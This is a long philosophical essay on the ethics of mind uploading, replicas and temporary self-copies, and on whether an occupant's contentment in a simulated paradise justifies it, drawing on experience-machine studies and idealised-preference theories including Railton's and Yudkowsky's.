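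Petersen's argument is convincing when the task is laundry. Somebody who loves folding sheets, has time for other things and can stop if the pleasure fades may be better off than many people with jobs. Schwitzgebel and Garza are more convincing about the probe and Adams's animal, whose makers gave them a desire to do something that kills them. The brother's replica could be in either position. It might like his company, or it might like whatever he does to it, in which case its cheerfulness would not protect it if he became cruel.

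Petersen's point about brainwashing also depends on when the operator makes his edits. If he edits the woman's data before running it, no replica loses any desires. But if he runs a faithful replica first and edits it after it refuses, he overrides a person's refusal. In both cases he uses the woman's mind to make the replica, whereas making Petersen's robots does not require using an existing person's mind.

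The brother could avoid her complaint by ordering a companion modelled on nobody. He may feel that a stranger would not be the same, but if he misses having his sister choose to spend time with him, a replica the operator has altered to agree can't give him that either.

### Copying yourself

Sometimes people want copies of themselves. Karnofsky imagines a digital person who hires a company to make a temporary copy of them to help with a report at work. The copy wakes up in a hotel room, joins a video call, and sees the original. The original wants it to write half the report, have dinner with its favourite people, and then go to sleep for good. The copy protests that it wanted to make a copy, not to be one.

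In Karnofsky's story, the original chose to be copied, and the copy remembers agreeing. But the character only half listened to the company's explanation and pictured waking up as the original. Better consent would require imagining the day as the copy. If someone makes 100 temporary copies, 101 people will remember agreeing, and only one of them will carry on as before. Anyone unwilling to be one of the copies should not sign up. Karnofsky thinks most people would imagine such a conversation first, and that companies could help by requiring consultations.

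Even a careful agreement can't bind the copy to everything. Perhaps it ought to write its half of the report, since it remembers promising and the deadline matters to people it loves. But people are entitled to change their minds about ending their lives, whatever they signed the day before. The original argues that the copy is going to sleep and will wake up as the original, minus a day's memories. A copy that accepts this may go ahead calmly, but one that thinks it would be dying should be allowed to stay alive even if it can't refute the argument.

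At first, the copy gains very little by refusing. It would lose its dinner, spend the day in its room and the few surrounding blocks, and still go to sleep permanently. When it persists, the original offers it retirement in a slower-running community if it finishes the work. The copy may instead stay at normal speed as something like an identical twin, but then neither of them could make a temporary copy again. This last option lets the copy refuse both the work and the permanent sleep. Because it also restricts the original, it gives people a reason to think carefully before they copy themselves.

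### Which consent each use needs

Different uses call for different permissions:

| Use | Permission from the original | What the replica is owed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot of a living person | Informed consent to making it and to each new kind of use, which she can withdraw | Nothing, unless it can feel or want things |
| Chatbot of a dead person | Consent given in life, and the agreement of the living people who will talk to it | Nothing, unless it can feel or want things |
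| Conscious replica for someone else | Informed consent to the copying, the role and any alterations | A say in how others treat it, and protection from deletion |
| Temporary copy of oneself | Agreement made while expecting to be the copy | Freedom to change its mind after waking |

A replica can consent to a game of chess, but its consent can't replace the permission the operator needed from the woman before he replicated her. Her permission would not be enough either if the replica woke up and refused its role.

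A right to leave would help a faithful replica, because it could then act on its refusal. The right would help little unless the replica knew about it, had somewhere to go, and could count on someone to keep running it. Even then, the replica would probably want most to go home, and it could not, because the woman is already living there. It would have to start again as somebody else, with 40 years of memories of another person's life.

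A right to leave matters less for a replica that the operator has altered to agree, because he can make sure it never wants to leave. The right would still be a useful safeguard if the replica remained able to grow bored or angry, and its choice to stay would then be meaningful. But the right does not answer the woman's complaint, because a replica that left her brother's world would still have her face and know her secrets.

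## Simulated paradises and the contented occupant

Suppose the woman's brother has spent ten years in his simulated paradise. Most evenings he has dinner with her replica. He has written several novels that his neighbours love, and he would say he was very happy if anyone asked. The operator has never adjusted his mood, so nobody can dismiss his happiness as something the operator set directly. If later approval can ever show that a choice was right, it should do so in this case.

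### A machine nobody complains about

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could make someone feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. She would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. In the tank, she would think it was all really happening.

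Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and suggested three reasons. People want to do things, not just to feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine would confine them to a world no deeper than what human beings can make. In his 1989 version, the choice was for life, and friendly beings from another galaxy ran the machines for everyone, so nobody had to stay out to look after other people.

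Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. It is just as much a problem for anyone who defers to later attitudes, because nobody in the machine objects to being there. If the occupant's contentment were all that mattered, everyone should plug in, including people who find the idea horrifying. Anyone who thinks it could be reasonable to refuse must believe that something besides that contentment matters.

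However, someone can be content without getting what he wants. Nozick points out that we would not wish our children a life in which critics only pretended to admire their work and a seemingly faithful partner had secret affairs, even if the children never found out. Someone deceived like this is happy because he thinks he is loved and admired, but he wants to actually be loved and admired. The brother wants readers and his sister's company, and he has neither. If a desire is satisfied only when the world is as the person wants it, as Bostrom assumes, the paradise frustrates the brother's most important desires while making him feel that they have been satisfied. Someone who deferred to what the brother wants, rather than to how he feels, might conclude that he should leave.

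Nozick makes the stronger claim that contact with reality is valuable whether or not a person desires it. If so, even an occupant who wanted only pleasant experiences would lack something valuable. A defender of deference must reject this claim but can still accept the point about the brother's frustrated desires.

### Choosing whether to leave

Nozick only predicted what people would choose. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) who read his scenario preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a fear that the machine might not work.

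The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a study published in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine a man at their door who apologises for a mix-up. He tells them that their whole life so far has been a computer program and that they can now unplug if they like. Of the students told nothing about their real life, 54% chose to return to it. Of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, 13% did, and of those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did.

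If people cared about reality above all, most should have wanted to leave, at least for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that they were attached to the life they had, real or not. This is status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to detect. In another version, De Brigard told students that their life outside was not at all like the one they knew, and 59% chose to stay.

Each condition had only 24 students, so the 54% who chose the undescribed life were 13 people, one more than chose the life in Monaco. The true share who would leave for Monaco could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The prison result is clearer, but it mainly shows that people dislike prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% as if it were the general result of reversing Nozick's question, which makes the effect look much larger than it was.

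The philosopher Basil Smith raised the more basic difficulty that anyone who unplugs loses everybody they have ever known, so a student might stay out of love for her family rather than an irrational preference for the familiar. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, makes this loss explicit. At a weekend conference, someone tells you that you live in an experience machine. A blue pill takes you out, and a red one will take you back with no memory of having left. Reality turns out to be slightly duller. Nearly all your friends and relatives are in machines of their own or never existed, and after a few conversations you realise that your real father is not the man you know as Dad. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, and he attributes this to status quo bias, although missing your children is also a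 good reason to take the red pill.

De Brigard's students imagined themselves as occupants who had just learned the truth. Among those whose imagined real life was not in prison, about half said they would leave and the rest said they would stay. If their answers are any guide, an occupant's contentment before he learns the truth is a poor predictor of whether he would endorse his life afterwards, but it would be wrong to assume that every occupant would be horrified.

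### Trading reality for pleasure

Weijers designed a case to make the status quo irrelevant. A stranger called Boris has just discovered that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose where to spend the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Life in the machine still includes apparent struggle and grief, but it is much more varied and enjoyable. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and everyone else. Of 77 students, 54.5% chose the machine.

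That is about 40 percentage points more than chose Nozick's machine, but the status quo explains only part of the gap. In slides for a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality. He concluded that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

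Rowland (*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 2017) objected that the comparison was still unequal, because Boris would enjoy the machine far more. People who value both reality and pleasure could choose the machine if it offered enough pleasure. Rowland therefore tested a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. He recruited 81 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 73 of them chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

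According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this study is badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. If the others had been indifferent, they should have split about evenly between the two boxes. A better objection is that choosing reality required no sacrifice from Boris, so even someone who thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that reality matters would choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much. About half of Weijers's students were prepared to give up reality for a much more enjoyable life. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions* similarly suggests that people reach such answers by weighing trade-offs, so the answers do not directly reveal what they think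 is valuable.

In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without changing what they perceive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The encyclopedia is right that the pill raises a different issue, whether our feelings should fit our circumstances, but the comparison is still useful here. If the brother took the pill, his real sister could still sit across the table and complain about his cheerfulness. The results suggest that losing contact with the real world puts more people off than getting pleasure from an artificial source.

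Weijers's 2018 experiments are the closest to the engineer's plan. He offered 140 Americans on Mechanical Turk a permanent place in a private machine, with no real people in it but "enhanced versions of all your favorite people". When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. Another 101 people read the same offer, but were also told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and that nobody would be in contact with them again. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

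The engineer could welcome the second figure, since he expects everyone to go. But it also suggests that the woman would find it hard to stay behind once everyone she loved had gone, even if she would have preferred them all to stay.

Philosophers are less keen on the machine. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter or leaned that way, and about 13% said they would. Bourget and Chalmers write in *Editors' thoughts* that they perhaps should have asked whether entering is rational, and that they left the details of the machine to the reader. A philosopher who answered no might therefore have been thinking of the value of truth or of family obligations. Professional training may also do little to make philosophers' answers more reliable. Löhr (2018), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, tested philosophers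 on several versions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that their answers were only slightly more consistent than other people's.

The experiments give some reason to distrust a quick refusal, because people do cling to what they know and misread the story. But they don't show that reality is worthless to the people who refuse. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as a possible explanation and points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find fulfilment there. But those users meet other human beings, who can bore them, contradict them and log off, while the brother's paradise has no such people.

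### What the occupant knows

The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman whose family loves him and whose colleagues respect him, and a second whose life feels exactly the same although everyone around him is deceiving him for personal gain. Both men would say they were happy, in the same words. Their reports are good evidence of how their lives feel, but no evidence of which man's family loves him. If being loved matters to how well a life goes, we cannot judge how well either man's life is going from his contentment alone.

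A hedonist will answer that the two lives are equally good, so there is nothing to reveal. But a hedonist does not need to defer to anyone's later desires. She would need only a reliable measurement of the brother's pleasure, even if he hated the operator for causing that pleasure.

Some false beliefs are harmless. A man who loves his garden may be wrong about who planted it, and he would love it just as much if he found out. The brother would probably take it much harder to learn that his sister had never come to dinner. Anyone who uses the brother's contentment as evidence should therefore ask whether he would still be content if he knew the truth. If he would not, his contentment shows that he likes the life he thinks he has, which differs from his actual life.

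Now suppose he does know. He remembers the outside world, knows that his dinner companion is a replica, and can leave any morning for a flat that his real friends have kept for him. If he has stayed for ten years on those terms, that is good evidence that the life suits him, similar to the evidence we have about emigrants who could afford to go home and don't. The evidence weakens over time, because his friends outside may drift away, and by the tenth year he might stay only because he has nowhere better to go. Regular visits outside would keep his comparison of the two lives up to date.

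Many occupants would fall between these two cases. In Nozick's first version, the person leaves the tank every two years and learns the truth, but she has only ten minutes to think about it. She has just discovered that the husband she adored does not exist, and the quickest relief is to go back and forget. When Weijers tested this version, 9% of those who refused said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. If she spent six months outside and then chose the tank again, her choice would count for much more.

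People might also choose to be deceived. Astral Codex Ten imagines residents of Bostrom's utopia who have learned whether God exists, regret it, and want someone to erase the knowledge so that they can have blind faith again. A competent adult who understood the procedure could reasonably agree to it, perhaps with an instruction to restore the memory after 20 years. But it would be acceptable because she made an informed choice beforehand, and her contentment while she was ignorant would add little to the justification.

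Nozick objects to spending a whole life in the machine. He has no objection to using it for a while, since it might teach people something or give them pleasures that are fine in limited doses.

### An argument that the occupant would want nothing

Nozick assumes that the person in the tank has experiences and beliefs. On some philosophical accounts of thought, someone permanently sealed in a world that always did what they wanted would eventually have neither. The brother would then have no beliefs at all, rather than false ones, and he would not be content.

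The argument starts from René Descartes's worry that a powerful demon might be deceiving him about everything. In one version, a man came into existence a moment ago in an empty void, and a demon stimulates his brain so that he seems to be sitting by a fire, writing a book that he plans to discuss with his friends. The fire, the book and the friends don't exist. Most people would say he is thoroughly deceived, and they may then worry that they could be in the same position without knowing it.

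On one response, which philosophers associate especially with James Conant, the man is not deceived. To be deceived, he must believe something false, such as that there is a fire in front of him, and this requires his thoughts to be about fires. But he has never been near a fire or talked to anyone about one, so it is hard to see what could connect anything in his brain with fires. Proponents conclude that nothing does, and that he has no beliefs at all and so cannot be mistaken about the world.

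The response needs an account of what connects thoughts with things. The philosophers Robert Brandom and John McDowell offer very different ones.

For Brandom, having a belief is a social status, a little like owing money. Someone who says that a shirt is olive commits himself to its being green and gives up the right to call it red. Others can ask for his reasons and point out when he contradicts himself. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but it isn't claiming anything, because it doesn't understand that being red rules out being green. Brandom thinks that beliefs and desires exist only within this practice of giving and asking for reasons. The practice requires more than one participant, so the demon's victim, who has never dealt with anyone, cannot believe that there is a fire.

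McDowell starts with perception and action. He thinks that when a woman sees snow melting outside her window, she takes in the melting snow itself, not an inner picture that might or might not match it. When she means to paint her door white and succeeds, what she intended and what she achieved are the same fact. People also make mistakes. Two equal lines can look unequal in an optical illusion, and a drunk can fail to walk straight, but these are failures to do things that people can sometimes do. A creature that could never succeed would not have these abilities, so it could not fail at using them either.

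McDowell holds that such abilities belong to a life of "more or less competently inhabiting an environment", an idea he takes from the psychologist J. J. Gibson. A frog has to catch flies and avoid snapping turtles, so it perceives both, but the demon's victim has nothing to catch or avoid.

In the engineer's version of paradise, the simulated companions want whatever the user wants. If the brother says on Monday that his sister has always loved jazz, her replica agrees, and if he says on Thursday that she has always hated it, the replica agrees again. Nobody holds him to what he said on Monday, so by Brandom's standard he is no longer making claims. His surroundings also change to match his wishes. A glass is there when he reaches for one, and it becomes a trumpet if he would prefer that. He has nothing to cope with, so by McDowell's standard he is no longer perceiving or acting. McDowell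 uses the phrase "frictionless spinning in a void" for thought that has lost contact with the world.

If this is right, the permanently enclosed brother would have no beliefs, including the belief that his life was going well, and no desires to satisfy or frustrate. He might still utter the words "I'm glad I came", but he would not mean anything by them. People who defer to the occupant's later wishes would have nothing to defer to, even if all his sister's other objections were wrong.

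This worry differs from the fear that life without work or hardship would lack a purpose. A frog has no career or ideals, yet it meets McDowell's requirement by catching flies. On this view, the occupant of a complete paradise could not meet the requirement even in the way a frog does.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument shows only that the two positions are incompatible, so a reader can also run it backwards. If it seems obvious that the brother would go on wanting things, then the accounts of thought must be wrong, or at least their use against Descartes's demon must be. Most people will be surer that a man in a pleasant simulation has thoughts than of any theory about what thoughts require.

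The description of the paradise also raises a difficulty, because a world can grant every wish only if its occupant has wishes. When the brother wants a trumpet and gets one, he seems to have carried out an intention perfectly, which on McDowell's account is a model case of having a mind. A supporter of the argument could answer that success is meaningless if failure is impossible. She could also say that the system at first grants wishes the brother brought from his earlier life, but that over the years his brain activity stops amounting to wishes while the system keeps responding to it. This is coherent, but it would make it very hard to tell when the loss happened, or whether it had happened at all.

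The brother's past also matters to whether he still has a mind. McDowell doubts that there need be a mind in a brain in a vat, but he allows that things may differ if the brain once had a body, since "perhaps memory can give subjectivity a tenuous foothold there". Dreams support this. A dreamer is largely cut off from her surroundings, yet she can dream about her mother because she has met her. Even someone in a long coma may have vivid dreams. So the brother would very probably still have beliefs and desires after ten years. After 10,000 years, when he remembered little of his old life, that foothold might be gone, and people whom the operator created inside a perfectly obliging world would never have had one.

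The argument also covers only complete and permanent immersion. If the brother spends his days in the simulation and his evenings with his real sister, she can tell him he is talking nonsense, and he has to cope with her stairs. So if the argument is sound, someone who enjoys 12 hours a day in a virtual world can't assume that 24 would be better. By giving up his remaining contact with the real world, he could lose everything, including his ability to enjoy the original 12 hours. The argument leaves open how much contact would be enough, though, and it would be strange if one afternoon a year made the difference between having a mind and not having one.

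The largest obstacle is the common view that a person's mind depends only on what happens inside the brain, or inside the computer that runs it. Many people who look forward to uploading hold this view, and Karnofsky's argument about replacing neurons one at a time relies on something like it. Suppose a man in a real house and a man in a simulated paradise have brains in exactly the same state. The common view implies that they are thinking the same thing, but on the views drawn from Brandom and McDowell, the man in the paradise may not be thinking at all.

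That doesn't require a soul. A forged banknote can be physically identical to a real one and still not be money, because of where it came from. Brandom and McDowell hold that thoughts likewise depend on surroundings and history, which are as physical as brains. They don't reserve thought for living things either, so a machine that could give reasons or cope with an environment could qualify.

Even so, their accounts are about thoughts that represent the world. Some philosophers believe there are also raw feelings that represent nothing, and that pleasure may be one of them. If so, the enclosed brother could still feel wonderful after he had stopped believing or wanting anything. That might satisfy a hedonist, but it couldn't satisfy someone who defers to later desires, because a feeling that isn't about anything can't be approval of the decision to enter.

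### Simulated worlds as real ones

Nozick set aside the question of whether the machine's experiences might "constitute a real world". David Chalmers thinks that a simulation does. His "The Matrix as Metaphysics" (2005) argues that a person who had always lived in a simulation would be right about most things. If she believed there was a table in front of her, there would be one, and she could be wrong only about what it was ultimately made of, which would be computation. His *Reality+* (2022) argues that virtual objects are real digital objects and that people can live good lives among them.

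If Chalmers is right, the brother does have an environment, because his paradise contains digital chairs that he can see and sit on. A supporter of the argument from Brandom and McDowell can reply that, by the same reasoning, the demon's victim has a digital or demonic fire, so he has beliefs after all and Conant's answer to the sceptic fails. Chalmers can accept this because he answers the sceptic differently, by arguing that the victim of a sufficiently thorough demon would have beliefs that were mostly true.

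His answer is most convincing for a simulation with stable rules, in which a cup stays in the cupboard when nobody is looking and breaks when somebody drops it. It is less convincing for a world that changes to suit one man's moods. In *Reality+* Chalmers himself distinguishes virtual worlds, where people make real choices and can meet each other, from Nozick's machine, which plays back a life programmed in advance.

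Chalmers's argument also works better for people born in a simulation than for people who enter one later. Someone born there may use the word "sister" for a digital person and be right that she has one. The brother learned the word outside, and for 40 years he used it for a particular woman. When he thinks that his sister has come to dinner, he is thinking about that woman, who is at home. His belief is therefore false, even if Chalmers is right that the simulated table is real.

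The operator could try to meet the demands of Brandom and McDowell by making the paradise less responsive to the brother's wishes. He could fix the weather and the laws of physics so that the brother sometimes got wet. He could also supply companions who disagreed with the brother, kept track of what he had said, and wanted things of their own. Because Brandom's account does not exclude machines, these companions could give and ask for reasons, and the brother could go on thinking for as long as they argued with him.

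Disagreement might not be enough if the brother can switch it off. If the replica challenges him about jazz only because he enjoys a debate, and gives in as soon as he stops enjoying it, he still decides what counts as being right. The operator would have to provide companions who can hold him to facts he can't wish away, as a chess program does. The program has no feelings about the game, but if it beats him, he has lost, whatever he wishes. In ordinary life, the replica would have to be able to tell him that he had promised to come on Tuesday, refuse to forget it, and go home angry.

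A companion like that may well be a person, whose own consent would then matter. It also could not be the companion the engineer described. To make the brother's approval worth consulting, an operator would have to give him friends who could refuse him, which is what his sister wanted from her own friends when she declined to upload. And if nobody had told him that the woman arguing with him about jazz was a replica, he would still be wrong about who she was, no matter how good the argument was.

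## Asking informed people before the change

The woman of 40 could use what uploads know and still decide for herself whether to upload. She could consider what she would want if she had their knowledge. If other people have already uploaded, she could ask them about it, and if the procedure is reversible, she could try living as an upload for a month and then change back.

### A better-informed version of oneself

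In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton gives an influential account of idealised desires, the ones a person would have if better informed. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make this worse. Railton describes a version of Lonnie, called Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, history and circumstances, can imagine any outcome vividly, and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his aims. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, even though he knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them.

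Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were in Lonnie's position, because what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself may not help Lonnie. The LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know them.

In Railton's account, the adviser's wishes indicate what is good for Lonnie but do not make it good. Facts about his body and situation make clear liquids good for him and also explain why Lonnie-Plus recommends them. The philosopher David Enoch thinks that idealising usually makes sense only if there is an independent truth to find. By analogy, a watch's flat battery matters only because there is a correct time, independent of what the watch shows. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that a person's desires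 can determine what is good for her, and not just indicate it, provided that she understands what she is choosing between.

Suppose the woman had an adviser like Lonnie-Plus. The adviser would know that the upload would be content, but also who the upload's friends would be and what she would have stopped caring about, and could still tell the woman to refuse. Deferring to later desires means accepting the upload's judgment, which depends on whatever values the upload has by then. The adviser starts from the values the woman has at 40, so if a change is bad by those values, coming to like it later does not make it an improvement.

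### Extrapolating what humanity wants

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies a related idea to humanity. He asked what a superintelligent AI should aim at, and did not trust its programmers to write down the right moral principles. He proposed that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that this process starts with people who exist now. It suggests that nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips, although they might never agree on pizza toppings.

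Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a sense in which Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants, judging by Fred's own standards.

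In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky imagines himself addicted to heroin and thinking heroin is a wonderful idea. He does not want that opinion to count as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather judge that future by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he would acquire later. By the same test, the woman can count it as a loss that an upload would no longer mind whether somebody had designed her friends, while someone who deferred to the upload would find that indifference reassuring.

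Extrapolation can still take someone a long way from what they now believe. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolated wish short-distance if the person would readily agree once somebody explained it, medium-distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and long-distance if the person would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people helping a friend should keep to short distances, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". An operator who follows this rule can correct the woman's factual mistakes, but has to stop if she understands him and still refuses.

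Yudkowsky allowed an AI to look further ahead, but wanted it to listen more carefully for "no" than for "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Likewise, if uploaded people 1,000 years from now were enthusiastic about uploading for reasons we can't understand, that would be a weak reason to upload anybody today, but a better reason to preserve the technology. Later in the same essay, however, he decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make it too hard for people to replace that design with a better one.

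### Whether one adviser could judge both lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that basing someone's good on fully informed preferences is unworkable. His argument, as *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* reports it, starts from the claim that people can judge some lives only by living them. But living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. So Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and finally gets all the memories back. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it, and the adviser would judge it from a viewpoint she did not have at the time. The process might also drive her mad. And versions of her from different times might disagree, so we would have to decide which one to believe.

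Sobel also worries that the adviser might think the ordinary person she advises would be better off dead, much as a brilliant person might feel about the prospect of living with severe brain damage. One commenter on the post replies that the adviser would instead recommend raising the person to her own level. This addresses the worry about death but not the woman's complaint. An adviser who had spent centuries as an upload might recommend uploading because she had come to find human life pitiful.

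Connie Rosati's objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review, concern the adviser's character. Someone who lacks empathy may hurt her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser would need empathy to understand how they feel, but would then care about things that she doesn't. If the adviser also had to compare a life of sympathy with a life of determined insensitivity, fully appreciating both might require changing so completely from one to the other that the adviser had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

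Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objections apply only to accounts that require full information, so one that requires only what the person is capable of knowing might escape them. That seems enough for the woman, who needs only the most important facts about two possible lives, not an adviser who has lived them all. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, likewise notes that the argument requires an adviser who never errs. An adviser who is sometimes wrong can't define what is good for the woman, but can still provide evidence about it.

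Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, though her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that such ideals can count as part of what motivates her. The woman's adviser would then have to consider who she wants to be as well as what she would enjoy.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament. A computer would simulate versions of the woman who had developed in different ways from different starting points, and they would vote and bargain. This avoids requiring one adviser to live two incompatible lives, but someone would have to allocate the seats. If 90 of 100 members had spent centuries as uploads, they could outvote the members who had stayed human. According to the post, accurate simulations might also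 be people to whom their makers owed something. The woman might therefore take on obligations to dozens of people by trying to find out whether she wanted to become an upload.

### Who sets the conditions

Accounts of idealised preference typically ask what someone would want if she reflected rationally, with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, or preferences about what one's preferences should be. Someone might instead think that her true preferences emerge in the most emotional parts of her life. Her attachment to her friends may look sentimental when she reflects alone in a quiet room but seem the most important thing in her life at a friend's funeral, so an operator who chose the setting could influence the result.

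The woman could choose the conditions herself, but a better-informed version of her might choose different ones, and she would need a further standard to decide between them. Eventually she has to rely on standards she accepts without idealising them first. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A mild wish to be less attached to her friends is a poor reason to ignore how much she loves them.

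How she learns the facts can also affect what she wants. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Denny, who knows that donating $10,000 would save several lives but would rather buy a grand piano. If he imagined the lives more vividly, he would want to donate. An operator could use the same effect by showing the woman beautiful films of uploads' lives and a page of statistics about the people they left behind. Railton suggested that someone could approach full information through a series of small changes in belief if their order made no difference in the end, but he called that a big "if". If the order does matter, the woman may have no single fully informed preference.

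In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The adviser now wants his less informed self to convert, although that self has been given no good reason to. Shemmer proposes that advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the advised person has good reason to trust. Otherwise it is an imposition rather than advice. Shemmer thinks that an account with this limit no longer matches our ordinary idea of well-being. But the limit is sensible for deciding whether to upload, because it separates what an adviser has learned from what she has merely come to like.

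Part of the original problem returns, because informing someone can change her, and whoever controls the information can influence her verdict. But the problem is smaller, because accurate information about a bad life, unlike an operator's adjustments, should make people less likely to choose it. The woman can also examine the conditions at 40 and reject them without losing anything.

### Asking people who have gone first

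If L. A. Paul is right that people can't judge a transformative experience by imagining it, they may be unable to get this information. Paul compares becoming a parent to seeing red for the first time after a life without colour.

In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) first denies that parenthood is so mysterious. Before she had a child, she had at times felt almost parental towards a sister seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend with a new baby and loved the baby too. Loving her own child felt much as she had expected. She had not known beforehand whether her pregnancy would be easy or difficult, but she could imagine either. This reply helps less with uploading, because nothing in the woman's life resembles existing as software.

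Harman's second reply helps her more. Imagine a mysterious box that many people have opened. They all say it gave them an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, they don't seem deluded, and their lives seem more fulfilling afterwards. You can reasonably conclude that opening the box would be good for you, even if you have no idea what the experience is like. If everyone who opened it had come away miserable, you could reasonably leave it shut. Harman thinks that a woman who can't imagine parenthood can decide rationally by relying in the same way on what parents and childless people tell her. If they mislead her, she may choose badly, but her choice will still have been rational.

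People who report on a change have also been changed by it, so Harman recommends asking them for their reasons. If a mother says her life is better mainly because she can't bear the thought of not having her son, she may be expressing her attachment to him without having compared her life with the one she would have had without him. A mother's judgement deserves more trust if she describes what she gained and lost by having her child and how she would otherwise have lived.

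An upload who says "I would never have met my husband" tells the woman little about whether to upload too. The woman would learn more from hearing that the upload sees her old friends twice a year, that a company designed most of her new ones, and that she stopped noticing after a few weeks. The upload might mention this as a point in favour of uploading. The woman can accept the facts and still find them appalling. She doesn't have to share the upload's values to learn from her, although those values will influence what the upload thinks is worth mentioning.

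The choice of witnesses matters as much as the questions. Because the woman has refused to upload, she would learn more from people who had shared her objections and uploaded only because they were dying, or from anyone who had come back, than from eager volunteers. She should also find out what happened to people who hated it, since they may have asked the operator to stop running them and so can't tell her. Harman notes that for a long time people did not publicly discuss how common postnatal depression was, and uploads might be equally reluctant to admit that they were lonely. Even ideal witnesses couldn't tell her whether she would survive the procedure, and the first person to upload would have nobody to ask.

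### Trials, exits and delay

A trial lets the woman judge from her own experience. Sobel compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the taster cleanses her palate between flavours, is equally hungry each time, and tries the flavours in different orders. A fair trial of uploading would take similar care. The woman might spend a month as an upload and a month at home before answering, so she didn't decide in the excitement of arrival or the relief of return. The contract should specify a month of experienced time, because an upload running 1,000 times faster than a brain would live through about 83 years in one calendar month.

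Railton warned that giving someone the information she needs to discover her interests might disturb her psychology and alter what we were trying to measure. He thought this called for caution, not scepticism, since merely asking people about their preferences can affect their answers. Tasting ice cream doesn't usually change a person, but a month as an upload could affect her answers much more than being asked would. The operator could restore her body and still leave her with a new craving, as a month on heroin could.

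Erasing the month from her memory might remove the craving, but it would also remove what she had learned. She could read a report she had written as an upload, and she would be an unusually well-chosen witness. But she would have to trust a writer whose values might have changed, as she would with a report by somebody else.

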